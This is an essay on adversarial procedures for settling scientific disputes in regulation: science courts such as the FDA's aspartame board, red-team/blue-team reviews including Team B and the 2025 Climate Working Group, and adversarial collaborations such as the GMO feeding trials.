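The board decided the tumour question against Searle. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by the congressional audit office, sets out the board's reasoning. In one of Searle's long rat studies, 3.5 per cent of the animals that ate no aspartame developed brain tumours. The board found this rate "bizarre" and discounted the study. In another, there was one tumour in the control group, then 4, 1, 5 and 2 as the dose increased, with no obvious trend. But the board combined the two lower-dose groups and the two higher-dose groups,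 which gave rates of 3.1 and 4.3 per cent and made aspartame look more dangerous at higher doses. It also believed that two rats had died of tumours at 8 and 16 weeks. It revoked the approval until further animal tests could settle the matter.

Searle and the Bureau pointed out two errors, but only in their written objections to the ruling. The two rats had actually died at about 69 and 76 weeks, and regrouping the doses after the event makes a false trend easier to find. Opponents who knew the data would probably have caught both errors in a draft.

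A new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, made the final decision after taking advice from a panel of FDA staff. The panel agreed that the board had made errors, but three of the five members who reviewed the tumour question thought that Searle's studies did not conclusively rule out a risk. According to UPI (1987), the statistician Satya Dubey wrote in a memo that the tumour data were too "worrisome" for him to recommend approval. The panel's statisticians calculated that the studies had only a 28 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent increase in the tumour rate. A study with a 90 per cent chance would have needed 320 rats of each sex at every dose, whereas Searle had used 40.

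Hayes approved aspartame in July 1981. He noted that the National Cancer Institute had found brain tumours in 2.2 per cent of untreated rats of the same strain, which was close to the rate in Searle's control groups. He therefore compared the treated rats with those controls and saw no effect. He discounted one tumour that had appeared after only eight weeks of feeding, because aspartame had probably not caused it. He also cited a Japanese study that the board had never seen. A lawyer on his panel said Hayes could not rely on that study, and Hayes wrote that the other evidence was sufficient without it.

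GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve aspartame. When its staff interviewed two of the board's members in 1986, neither wanted the approval reversed. The chairman still thought the board had been right to ask for more proof, but he no longer believed aspartame caused cancer. The other member said Searle had adequately answered the board's questions.

### The Depo-Provera board

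FDA used the procedure again for Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive made by Upjohn. The agency had granted the drug limited approval in 1974, withdrawn that approval after criticism in Congress and later refused to approve it for general use. Upjohn asked for a board, which held hearings in 1983. The *Report of the Public Board of Inquiry on Depo-Provera*, by Weisz, Ross and Stolley, addressed seven questions from the commissioner, including whether studies of beagles and monkeys indicated a potential risk.

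In October 1984 the board recommended against approval. Multinational Monitor's *The Case Against Depo-Provera* (1985) reported that the board called most of Upjohn's studies "uncoordinated" and "haphazard", and that its main concerns were cancer and cardiovascular disease. According to *Depo Provera*, Upjohn withdrew its application in 1986 but planned to return to FDA with World Health Organization data that showed no increase in cancers of the breast, liver or womb lining. FDA approved the drug in 1992, as Green notes in *Contraceptive Risk*.

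Both boards found the evidence too weak to establish safety. That finding is useful to a regulator if the law requires the manufacturer to prove safety, but much less so if the agency must prove harm.

### Why the Minnesota court never sat

The best-known attempt to hold a science court under that name concerned a power line. Paul Wellstone, who co-wrote a book on the dispute, said in an interview in the Studs Terkel Radio Archive that it began in June 1974, when a young farmer in western Minnesota learned by accident that two electricity cooperatives planned to run a large direct-current line over his land. He and his neighbours organised against the line, and opponents argued that it would endanger people's health.

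A state agency held hearings, rejected the health claims and allowed construction. The courts upheld its decision, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020). In early 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and their opponents for months, but the two sides never agreed on a procedure, and by the spring of 1978 the proposal had failed.

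Supporters of the idea blamed the timing. The utilities already had their permission, so they had much to lose from a hearing and little to gain. The protesters had more reason to want one. A December 1977 newsletter, now in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, urged both a halt to construction and a science court. Mazur saw the same pattern in every such exchange he knew of. The side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, and somebody had to push the other side into it.

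By then the dispute was also about more than electric fields. Protesters were blocking surveyors and damaging equipment, and gunfire injured a guard. Tripp, a farmer who went to jail over the line and wrote *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980), ran against Perpich in the 1978 primary with Mike Casper, a physicist and early critic of the science court. They won 20 per cent of the vote. A finding that the fields were harmless would not have explained why the line had to cross these farmers' land. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concludes that the format could help with narrow regulatory disputes among scientists, but not after the controversy has reached the public. One failed negotiation is weak evidence for a general rule, though Mazur's experience is consistent with it.

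### Leaving out the judges

Mazur had more success with a small exchange in New York, also about power lines. Two scientists, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, had warned of a hazard from the lines. They and their opponents had appeared at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their differences directly. Mazur asked Becker and Marino for a list of factual claims and sent it to the opponents, who complained that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and the opponents generally thought it much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the two sides could isolate their factual disagreements.

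Kantrowitz held fuller hearings at universities, on the chemical leak at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Mazur reports that the experts there always disagreed about less than they had expected. Nobody could resolve the few disagreements that remained, usually because the data did not exist. He concluded, to his surprise, that the judges were unnecessary. If they would only report that nobody knew the answer, the agency might as well have a referee help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

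Field is less sure. He argues that people who benefit from the status quo seldom bargain unless they might otherwise lose, so someone may need the power to declare the evidence inadequate. The aspartame case supports his argument. Searle had to answer the board because its ruling would keep the sweetener off the market unless the commissioner overturned it.

### Objections and replies

Critics in the 1970s doubted that a court could separate facts from values. Casper argued that even deciding which factual questions matter depends on political judgements. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, applies this point to chemicals that may cause cancer. Estimating a human risk from rat tumours requires the science-policy choices that the National Research Council committee described in 1983. Cranor argues that if a court removed every such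 choice, the opponents might agree only on the tumour counts, which would be of little use to an agency.

Mazur calls this objection a red herring. He was concerned about scientists whose facts change according to the policy they favour, and he found it easy to ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made people ill without asking what the government should do for them. But Cranor's problem arises when someone has to rule on a contested claim, and the exchange Mazur refereed stopped before that point. Hayes's panel did face the problem. The law required a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless. Two of the three doubters told GAO that they would have refused approval because the evidence showed neither safety nor danger. The third said that in Hayes's place he would probably have approved it. They could not have settled how much certainty was reasonable by arguing further about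 the rat studies.

Other critics objected to the adversarial format. Lawyers argue to win, and a hearing can be fair to both sides without being accurate. It can also leave out positions that neither side has an interest in defending. Some of the doubters on Hayes's panel rejected the board's method of merging doses but still thought the studies inadequate, partly for reasons that nobody had raised at the hearing. Mazur had once hoped that pushing opponents to extremes would clarify their differences. That may work when a question has two possible answers, but the toxicologists could hold half a dozen views about how the preservative's risk changes with dose.

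Cross-examination can also be slow. Field mentions a federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts, which lasted more than ten years and filled over 7,700 pages. James Miller, in *Regulators and Experts* (1977), suggested a cheaper version in which agencies would keep their existing hearings but let experts question each other directly rather than through lawyers. More than half of the 22 US agencies he surveyed prohibited such questioning.

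Selecting the judges could restart the fight. The lawyer Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone who understands the dispute well enough to judge it has probably already taken a view. Drawing judges from neighbouring fields reduces bias, but they know less about the subject. The aspartame board might not have mistaken the ages of two rats if it had known Searle's studies better. Letting each party nominate candidates, as FDA did, seems a reasonable compromise. The parties attacked the board's reasoning in detail, objecting mainly to its analysis and the scope of its inquiry.

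The most alarmed critics feared that a court's verdict would carry too much authority and silence dissent. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, more mildly, predicted that readers would forget the judges' caveats. The aspartame ruling did not silence anyone, since Hayes overturned it within ten months, but Nelkin's prediction had some basis. The board had withdrawn approval only until Searle did more tests, yet seven years later UPI reported that it had voted "to ban aspartame".

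### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk accepts that facts and values are hard to separate and would not try to separate them. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she also criticises Kantrowitz's design as elitist because only scientists take part. Her version starts with a choice between two policies, such as a strict and a looser Covid-19 lockdown. Scientists who support each policy make their case and question each other in public. A randomly selected jury of citizens then chooses one.

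Pamuk thinks such a hearing would have helped in early 2020, when US health officials jointly told people that masks did not work and then reversed their advice. Citizens would have heard earlier that scientists disagreed, and how much. She admits that seeing experts argue might make some people distrust all of them, and that jurors would need better scientific education than many citizens have now.

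Pamuk was describing a proposal and did not mention any test of it. Her design responds to the criticism that scientists let their values influence their findings without saying so, since it openly asks jurors to apply their own values. But it keeps the two-sided format and drops the factual report. If a jury refused the preservative, the agency would not know whether the jurors believed the rat study or simply saw no need for longer-lasting bread. The agency could ask them to vote on the two questions separately, but that would bring back the separation of facts from values that Pamuk wants to avoid.

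### When the format is worth its cost

The FDA received the aspartame board's ruling 16 months after announcing the board, so a full science court could not advise the food agency by 30 June. Exchanging written statements is much cheaper, and an agency could start with that in most factual disputes. It should appoint judges only if the resulting list contains a disagreement that would affect the decision and that existing evidence might resolve. If the toxicologists need a feeding study that nobody has done, the money would be better spent on that study.

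A hearing also needs both sides to have something at stake. This is easiest to arrange before the agency has decided, or while a product is off the market pending the result. The agency should state the standard of proof in advance, let the parties check the judges' draft for factual errors, and commit to answering the findings in writing.

An organiser can often tell early that the process is going wrong. One sign is prolonged negotiation over whether to hold a hearing, which in Minnesota was still going on a year after the governor suggested one. Another is claims that are still too vague to test after a second round of revision, which suggests that one side does not want an answer. Later warning signs include judges starting to decide how much risk is acceptable and officials quoting the verdict without the list of things that nobody could establish.

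## Red-team/blue-team reviews

Suppose the food agency has already drafted its assessment of the preservative. It can then skip much of the negotiation that a science court needs and simply recruit people to attack the draft. In a red-team/blue-team review, a red team of critics looks for errors in a document and a blue team, usually its authors, defends it. The names come from military exercises in which one group played the enemy and tried to find the weak points in a plan while the planners could still fix them. Intelligence agencies later applied the idea to written estimates. (AI developers also talk about red-teaming, but they mean testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully, which is a different activity.)

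### How a review works

The version most relevant to regulators comes from Steven Koonin, a physicist who served in President Obama's Energy Department. Guillen (2017), in *Ebell*, traced it to Koonin's April 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article, which proposed such a review for climate science.

The organisers choose a fixed text, preferably one that officials are about to rely on. The red team writes a critique, the blue team replies, and the teams exchange further documents until they have nothing new to add. An independent commission moderates and holds hearings at the end. The public can read the whole record, including the commission's report on where the teams agree, where they still disagree and what might settle the remaining disagreements.

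The food agency's draft might estimate the added cancer risk at 1 in 8,000, assuming that risk is proportional to dose. The red team would object that the study tested only one dose, so its results fit a threshold just as well. The blue team might reply that the agency presumes there is no threshold for carcinogens unless somebody shows otherwise. In the next round, the red team would have to produce evidence for a threshold or admit it has none. The referee could then record that a study at a tenth of the dose would help settle the question.

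Freezing the text for the review prevents the authors from answering a criticism by quietly rewording the passage, and requires the critics to identify the sentence they object to.

A red-team/blue-team review, unlike a science court, gives the two sides unequal jobs. The blue team has to defend a whole assessment, while the red team can succeed by finding a few serious mistakes. That makes the review an efficient way to improve a draft. But an assessment with mistakes may still be closer to the truth than its critics' views, and nobody can check this unless the critics give their own estimates, as one red team did in 1976.

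### Team B

In the 1960s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. Critics suspected that its estimates were still too low, and President Ford's intelligence advisory board pressed for an outside check. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to an experiment in which panels of outsiders would see the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts and write competing assessments. Two panels examined technical questions about the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the quality of Soviet air defences at low altitude. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

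Pipes's panel accused the analysts of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. The panel believed the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win such a war, and its members were already inclined towards this view. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one part of the range of expert opinion.

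The panel predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was about 235. The panel also considered whether the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without listening for them. It found no evidence of one, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a system that American intelligence had missed, a suggestion that no observation could have counted against.

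In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B was right that the CIA had systematically underestimated the Soviet threat in the past, but by the time it said so, the agency was overestimating it. A panel recruited to argue that the estimates were too low was unlikely to notice this change, but a second red team told to look for exaggeration might have.

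### The 2017 plan for climate science

The climate case concerns EPA's endangerment finding. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles if they add to air pollution that it can reasonably expect to harm people's health or welfare. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) recounts that EPA concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases from vehicles meet this test. That finding became the basis for limits on emissions from cars and trucks.

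In June 2017 Koonin drafted an announcement for EPA, which appears in an email exchange between Koonin, Jackson and Bowman (2017). A "credentialed Red Team" would write a detailed criticism of the Climate Science Special Report, a federal assessment then in final draft. The government would publish the criticism alongside the draft report, and the report's authors would respond. Koonin did not mention further rounds or a referee in the announcement, but he wrote that more details would follow over the summer.

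Koonin argued that peer review is an imperfect check on research papers and a worse one on summaries of them. He said that earlier government assessments had made misleading statements, and that anyone could show this from the assessments' own references. He wrote that the critique of the new report would be "very short" if the report was accurate.

He also wanted the agencies responsible for the report to cooperate. EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, wanted a more theatrical event and suggested televising it, according to E&E News' *Pruitt’s climate clash was declared dead. There’s a Plan B*. A source in E&E News' *White House called Pruitt’s climate plans ‘out of control’* said Pruitt intended "to really attack the science behind the endangerment finding". President Trump liked the idea, but his chief of staff, John Kelly, opposed it. Kelly had stopped it by early 2018, according to SEJ's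 *Pruitt Wanted Red Team Climate Science Debate. Kelly Stopped Him*.

### The Climate Working Group

In the spring of 2025 Trump's new energy secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five people to write a report on climate science: Koonin, the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that all five had questioned the consensus that climate change poses severe risks.

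The members agreed to serve on condition that no government official would edit their work, and they wrote in the report that the department had honoured this, but officials chose the question and the timetable. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that later sued, quotes emails that the government had to disclose. In April 2025 a political appointee told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. He also told them that EPA wanted the document to carry the Energy Department's name. The members were assured in another email that EPA would wait for their work and use it in its rule. The group met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated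 federal law, judge rules*.

The group had a draft by 27 May. The department released the finished report on 29 July, the same day EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, signed a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. The proposal cited the group's work 22 times, so EPA had based part of its case on the critique before any outside scientist could respond to it.

Wright called for "open, respectful, and informed debate" and invited comments for 30 days. More than 2,300 people and organisations responded, but Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, found most of the comments she looked at insubstantial. The serious reply, 459 pages with some 85 contributors, came on the last day, 2 September. In the summary of *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp argued that evidence of harm from climate change had strengthened since 2009 and that the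 five authors had failed to represent this adequately.

Curry congratulated them. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, quotes her calling this "exactly the kind of response and dialogue" her group had wanted. The next day Wright disbanded the group, a day before the government had to answer a lawsuit about it. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, calls the report a draft and blames the lawsuit for the suspension of the group's work.

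The closest thing to a second round took place in February 2026, when Christy, Koonin and McKitrick debated Dessler at the University of Texas at Austin. *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies* (Gavin, 2026), a hostile account, describes the debate as a rehash of the report.

The National Academies submitted their own assessment to EPA in September 2025. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, the 135-page document concluded that the science linking emissions to public harm had strengthened since 2009. The Academies were well placed to moderate an exchange between the two groups of authors, but nobody had asked them to.

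### What the court decided

Two advocacy organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued on 12 August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings and balanced membership. They wanted the group's records before EPA stopped taking comments on the repeal. On 17 September 2025 Judge William Young refused to order their release by then, because the plaintiffs could still use the records later to challenge a final decision. But he rejected the government's main defence, that the report was merely a review of the literature. He wrote that this claim "borders on sophistry", since the report ended by recommending a different approach to climate policy.

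In December the government stopped contesting the claims against the Energy Department. The judge ordered it to hand over the group's records, and in January he made it disclose the names of federal employees who had reviewed the report. The plaintiffs asked for much more in Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies* (2026). They wanted Young to annul the creation of the group and the transfer of its report to EPA, have the report taken off the department's website, and bar the group from further government work. They made the last request because Curry had reportedly said that officials had asked the same team to write the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main periodic report on the subject.

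In a four-page judgment on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the group was an advisory committee and that the violations were "now established as a matter of law". Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* notes that he considered the plaintiffs' injury remedied by the release of the records. He also dismissed EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken the Act. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists a declaratory judgment as the only relief he granted, so he did not annul anything or bar the group's members from working for the government again. An Energy Department spokesman pointed out that the ruling had left the report in place.

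The court also did not rule on whether the report was right about the climate. The lawsuit was about whether Wright had set up the group lawfully, which does not determine the quality of the group's report.

### How far the repeal relied on the report

EPA published its final repeal, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, on 18 February 2026. In a footnote, the agency wrote that it was not relying on either version of the group's report "for any aspect of this final action", citing concerns that commenters had raised and its new reading of the law. It also dropped an alternative argument from the proposal, in which Zeldin would have made a new finding that the science did not support the 2009 conclusions.

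The remaining reasons were mostly legal. EPA now held that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to address global warming. It therefore thought it "unnecessary and inappropriate" to resolve the scientific dispute. The agency wrote that Zeldin still had concerns about the 2009 science, but it dismissed the National Academies' report as irrelevant to a legal decision.

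EPA kept one quantitative argument, that the standards are futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower the global temperature in 2100 by only about 0.037 °C. For this estimate, EPA assumed that the climate models it used were valid and mentioned that the National Academies had approved of them. The working group had warned officials against "relying on flawed models".

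States, cities and advocacy groups are challenging the repeal in a federal appeals court. In a July 2026 motion, they complained that EPA had based the futility argument in its proposed repeal on the group's draft, then replaced the draft with an analysis whose methods nobody had seen. Menton (2026) quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* and ridicules it as a delaying tactic. So even by the challengers' account, EPA used the report to support its proposal but not the final rule.

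One member of the group had anticipated this in April 2025, sending the others an essay on why the administration might prefer to act "without a science paper" and remarking that it would be more complicated to argue that newer science had invalidated the finding. EPA instead rested the repeal mainly on a reading of the law, and so also gave up much of the deference it could have expected from courts on a technical question.

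### The case for trying again

None of this disproves Koonin's original complaint. A consensus report reflects its authors' choices about which studies matter and how to word the result. Reviewers can object, but they cannot publish a dissent next to the text, so a disagreement may be reduced to a cautious phrase or disappear. Curry, in an article that Koonin and colleagues discussed in their emails, blamed "all sorts of drivers and motivations" for the climate consensus and said these introduce biases.

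The bias can also run in the opposite direction from the one she had in mind. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that seas would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet agree on how to estimate it. The report disclosed the omission, but the numbers spread more widely than the caveat. A red team worried about ice sheets could have forced an open debate on the issue, but the Climate Working Group would have had little interest in doing so.

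Some evidence also suggests that critics of the mainstream have had a point. The working group objected to "extreme scenarios", and in 2026 the government proposed amending the latest National Climate Assessment because it used scenarios with very high emissions. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, Kopp (2026) asks the government to withdraw the amendment entirely, but agrees that those scenarios do not describe a likely or business-as-usual future. He would have the implications worked out in the next assessment, through the usual peer review. That may be enough, though readers who relied on the existing assessment might have wanted to see the argument sooner.

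The usual objection is that a contest between two teams makes a small minority look like half the profession. Jon White, a retired admiral and oceanographer, compared it to holding a red-team exercise on whether the sun would rise tomorrow, but he thought the method useful for testing how well places such as the naval station at Norfolk, Virginia, had prepared for rising seas. Senator Al Franken argued that peer review already serves the same purpose. His objection works better for individual papers than for summaries, where Koonin saw the problem. RealClimate (2026) replies that the big assessments have become good at avoiding errors by using only published work and having experts review every stage. It accuses the working group of repeating the mistakes that led to those rules.

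The events of 2025 offer modest support to each side. A provocative critique drew a detailed public reply in five weeks, much faster than a science court. But it did not show that the consensus was weak, at least in the judgement of the National Academies. Koonin's idea that an accurate report would attract only a short critique also looks doubtful, because critics selected for their disagreement will usually find plenty to write. Pielke, in *Science is Not Team Sport*, praised Dessler and Kopp for responding so quickly, but thought that the two reports together showed "how not to do scientific assessment".

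As a trial of Koonin's method, the episode was very incomplete:

| Step | Full method | Climate Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One assessment, fixed for the whole exchange | No single target; the group wrote a broad report of its own |
| Red team | Qualified critics of that text | Five people picked by the energy secretary |
| Blue team | The text's authors, who know they will have to reply | Scientists who organised themselves after the report came out |
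| Further rounds | Until neither team has anything new to add | No joint reply to the rebuttal before Wright disbanded the group |
| Referee | An independent commission | Nobody |
| Timing | The whole exchange ends before officials act | EPA signed its proposal on the day the report came out |

The teams swapped roles. Dessler, Kopp and their colleagues searched a fixed text for errors, and the supposed red team had to defend it.

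### Design choices

An agency that wants to use the method properly has to settle four things before anyone starts writing.

- An official who wants a particular result should not choose the red team, and neither should the authors of the text. An outside body could take nominations from all sides, as FDA did for the aspartame board. For the preservative it might appoint two red teams, one to argue that the draft exaggerates the cancer risk and one to argue that it understates it.
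- The referee should come from outside the agency and have the power to send back a reply that avoids the question. He or she need not declare a winner. A list of the objections that nobody managed to answer would be more useful to the official who has to decide.
- The agency should publish the text, the critiques and the replies together, along with the authors' financial interests and any instructions they received from officials. Critics who think an estimate is wrong should have to give their own, with a date if it is a forecast. Historians can check Team B's claim about bombers because it came with a number and a year.
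- The exchange has to finish before the agency commits itself. To decide by 30 June, the food agency could publish its draft on 1 March, the critiques on 1 April and the replies on 1 May. That would leave a month for another round and a month for the referee's report.

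## Studies designed jointly by opponents

A red team can show that a draft depends on an assumption, but it cannot supply missing data. If the toxicologists disagree about what a smaller dose of the preservative does to rats, someone has to test that dose. Usually one side runs the experiment, and the other then criticizes the strain of rat, the number of animals or the statistics. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design the study together, so they argue about these choices before running it.

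### A protocol for working with an opponent

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up the original version of the best-known protocol for such studies and tried it on a dispute of his own. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the dispute. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" misled some people, who might have added the two groups together when researchers asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists".

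Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test a wording that Hertwig thought unambiguous, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would persist. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. The error persisted in the first experiment. Students who read Hertwig's wording guessed on average that it fitted 40 women in 100, while other students guessed that only 25 in 100 were bank tellers of any kind. Each man could then ask for one more experiment. Hertwig removed an unrelated question about schoolteachers, and the averages were almost equal, at 22 and 21. Kahneman added five unrelated questions, and the gap returned.

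None of them had expected the extra questions to matter so much. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by resemblance. They still disagreed about why. A later repeat of the study found the error with Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but found no error with a second character called James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists this as a mixed result.

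The article proposes a protocol based on this experience. The opponents agree on the details of a first study and look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat. Each side says how it would interpret an unwelcome result, and the arbiter records this so that nobody can remember it differently later. If the sides dispute unpublished data, the first study should include a replication. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one further experiment, because people often think of good objections only after seeing a result they dislike.

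The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. The opponents commit to a joint article, to which each can add a comment of a fixed length. They also agree on deadlines, because delay tends to cause quarrels. The journal's *Erratum* (2001) later acknowledged that the method was less new than its inventors had believed. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had settled a dispute about goal-setting in much the same way in 1988, with Edwin Locke's help.

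### Does anyone change their mind?

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, three of whom had been arbiters. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because the sides argued at length about methods. But serious personal conflict was rare, and nobody thought the resulting paper was worse than their other work. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions.

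No respondent said that the results had favoured the other side, and several complained that their opponents had changed their views too little. Opponents can evidently agree on what happened in an experiment and still each think it supports them. One arbiter had a kinder explanation, that both sides had usually exaggerated and the results showed each to be right in some circumstances.

For the survey, Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects, one of which had broken up into separate papers. The survey's main weakness is that every reply came from a project that had led to publication or was close to it. It therefore cannot show how often these collaborations collapse, which an agency would probably most want to know before paying for one.

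More recent work has tried to make the negotiation easier. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) used a language model to extract the competing claims of two groups of psychologists and draft possible experiments, which the researchers refined. The groups' confidence in the main hypotheses converged once they saw the results. The study had no comparison with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the language model may not have contributed to the convergence. Researchers have also tried the method on AI risk, where a decisive experiment is much harder to find.

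All these psychologists could choose their own question and walk away if the project failed. Regulators have had to use looser versions of the method, in disputes where companies, campaigners and officials had already taken sides.

### Séralini's rats

NK603 is a maize that Monsanto engineered to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats developed more tumours over two years if they ate NK603, drank water containing Roundup, or both. Each group had ten rats of each sex. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and several national authorities rejected the study. The journal retracted it, and its editor said he had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Another journal republished it in 2014.

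Séralini's team had used Sprague-Dawley rats, a strain in which females often develop mammary tumours whatever they eat. In *Republished study*, the team replied that it had extended a 90-day Monsanto trial to look for general toxicity, and so did not need the 50 rats per group that a cancer study requires. That explains the design, but a trial too small to test for cancer can't show much about tumours. Even in a later trial with a less tumour-prone strain, 44 per cent of females on ordinary maize developed mammary tumours. At that rate, about one in five groups of ten would have two or fewer affected rats, or seven or more, by chance alone.

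Three publicly funded projects ran feeding trials of their own:

- GRACE was already under way when Séralini's paper appeared. It had 19 partners in 13 countries, according to GRACE's *Final Report Summary*, and tested MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, in four 90-day trials and one lasting a year.
- G-TwYST, also funded by the European Commission, was a direct response. From 2014 to 2018 it carried out two 90-day trials and a two-year trial of NK603.
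- GMO90+ was French. It fed rats both kinds of maize for up to six months and looked for early biological signs of later harm.

Inf'OGM (2013), a French group that monitors genetically modified crops, reported budgets of €3 million for the European two-year study and €2.5 million for the French project. It also gives a figure of €7.8 million for GRACE. *Conclusions d'études commandées relatives à la toxicité ou non des OGM*, by the French member of parliament Menuel, put the total cost at more than €15 million.

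### What the feeding trials found

The two-year trial used 720 rats. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) describe its five diets in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*. One diet contained ordinary maize. In the other four, NK603 grown with or without Roundup made up 11 or 33 per cent of the food. The cancer part of the trial had 50 rats of each sex on each diet, five times as many as Séralini had used. The researchers found no harm that they attributed to the maize or to Roundup.

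Male rats on the diet with the most Roundup-treated maize died significantly more often than the controls, and 17 of them died of pituitary tumours, compared with 12 controls. Steinberg and colleagues point out that these males had gained a lot of weight and that heavier rats tend to die sooner. They also note that pituitary tumours were no more common in this group overall (58 per cent, against 62 per cent of controls). Females on the same diet died less often than controls, though that difference could have been due to chance. The team's explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the data. Critics would have found it much harder to dispute if they had agreed beforehand on what a rise in deaths in a single group would mean.

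The trial could also have missed a fairly large effect. If a tumour normally affects 10 per cent of rats, the rate would have to rise to about 32 per cent for a trial with 50 rats per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. With 100 rats per group, it would have to rise to 24 per cent. Steinberg and colleagues conclude that long feeding trials are of little use without a specific suspicion to test. G-TwYST and GRACE's *Animal Feeding Studies for GMO Risk Assessment* (2018) advises the EU to stop requiring a 90-day trial for every new genetically modified plant.

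### Who took part, and who accepted the results

According to G-TwYST's *Final Report Summary*, the project began by contacting about 700 people and organisations. Representatives of 41 attended a planning workshop: 22 from regulatory authorities, nine from industry, eight from universities and two from civil society groups. Their input led the project to drop a two-year study of MON810 and instead run an extra 90-day trial in which maize made up half the diet. Later, 35 people signed non-disclosure agreements to see detailed data before publication, and the team answered 17 written comments. The project ran short of time for discussion towards the end because the Commission refused an extension.

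Testbiotech, a German organisation critical of genetic engineering, disputes this account. In *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence* (2018), it objected that the project had not invited civil society groups to help plan the study or choose the scientists. The attendance figures suggest that both accounts could seem right to the people giving them, because two groups out of 41 had a chance to comment on a plan but the researchers remained in charge of it.

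Dialogue over the French project barely began. Meunier (2014), in *FRANCE*, describes the first meeting, which France's food safety agency held with about a dozen organisations on 28 May 2014. Four of them left: Greenpeace France, the farmers' union Confédération paysanne, Inf'OGM and Criigen, a research group associated with Séralini. Greenpeace and the union complained that the protocol was already final. Inf'OGM had wanted a "debate on the debate" about which questions to ask, and objected to the presence of a Monsanto employee, who was representing an industry association. Criigen thought six months was too short and wanted the trial to include Roundup. A consumer group that stayed regretted that the others had not given the dialogue a chance, but said that losing half the participants put its legitimacy in doubt. The agency replaced the dialogue with information meetings.

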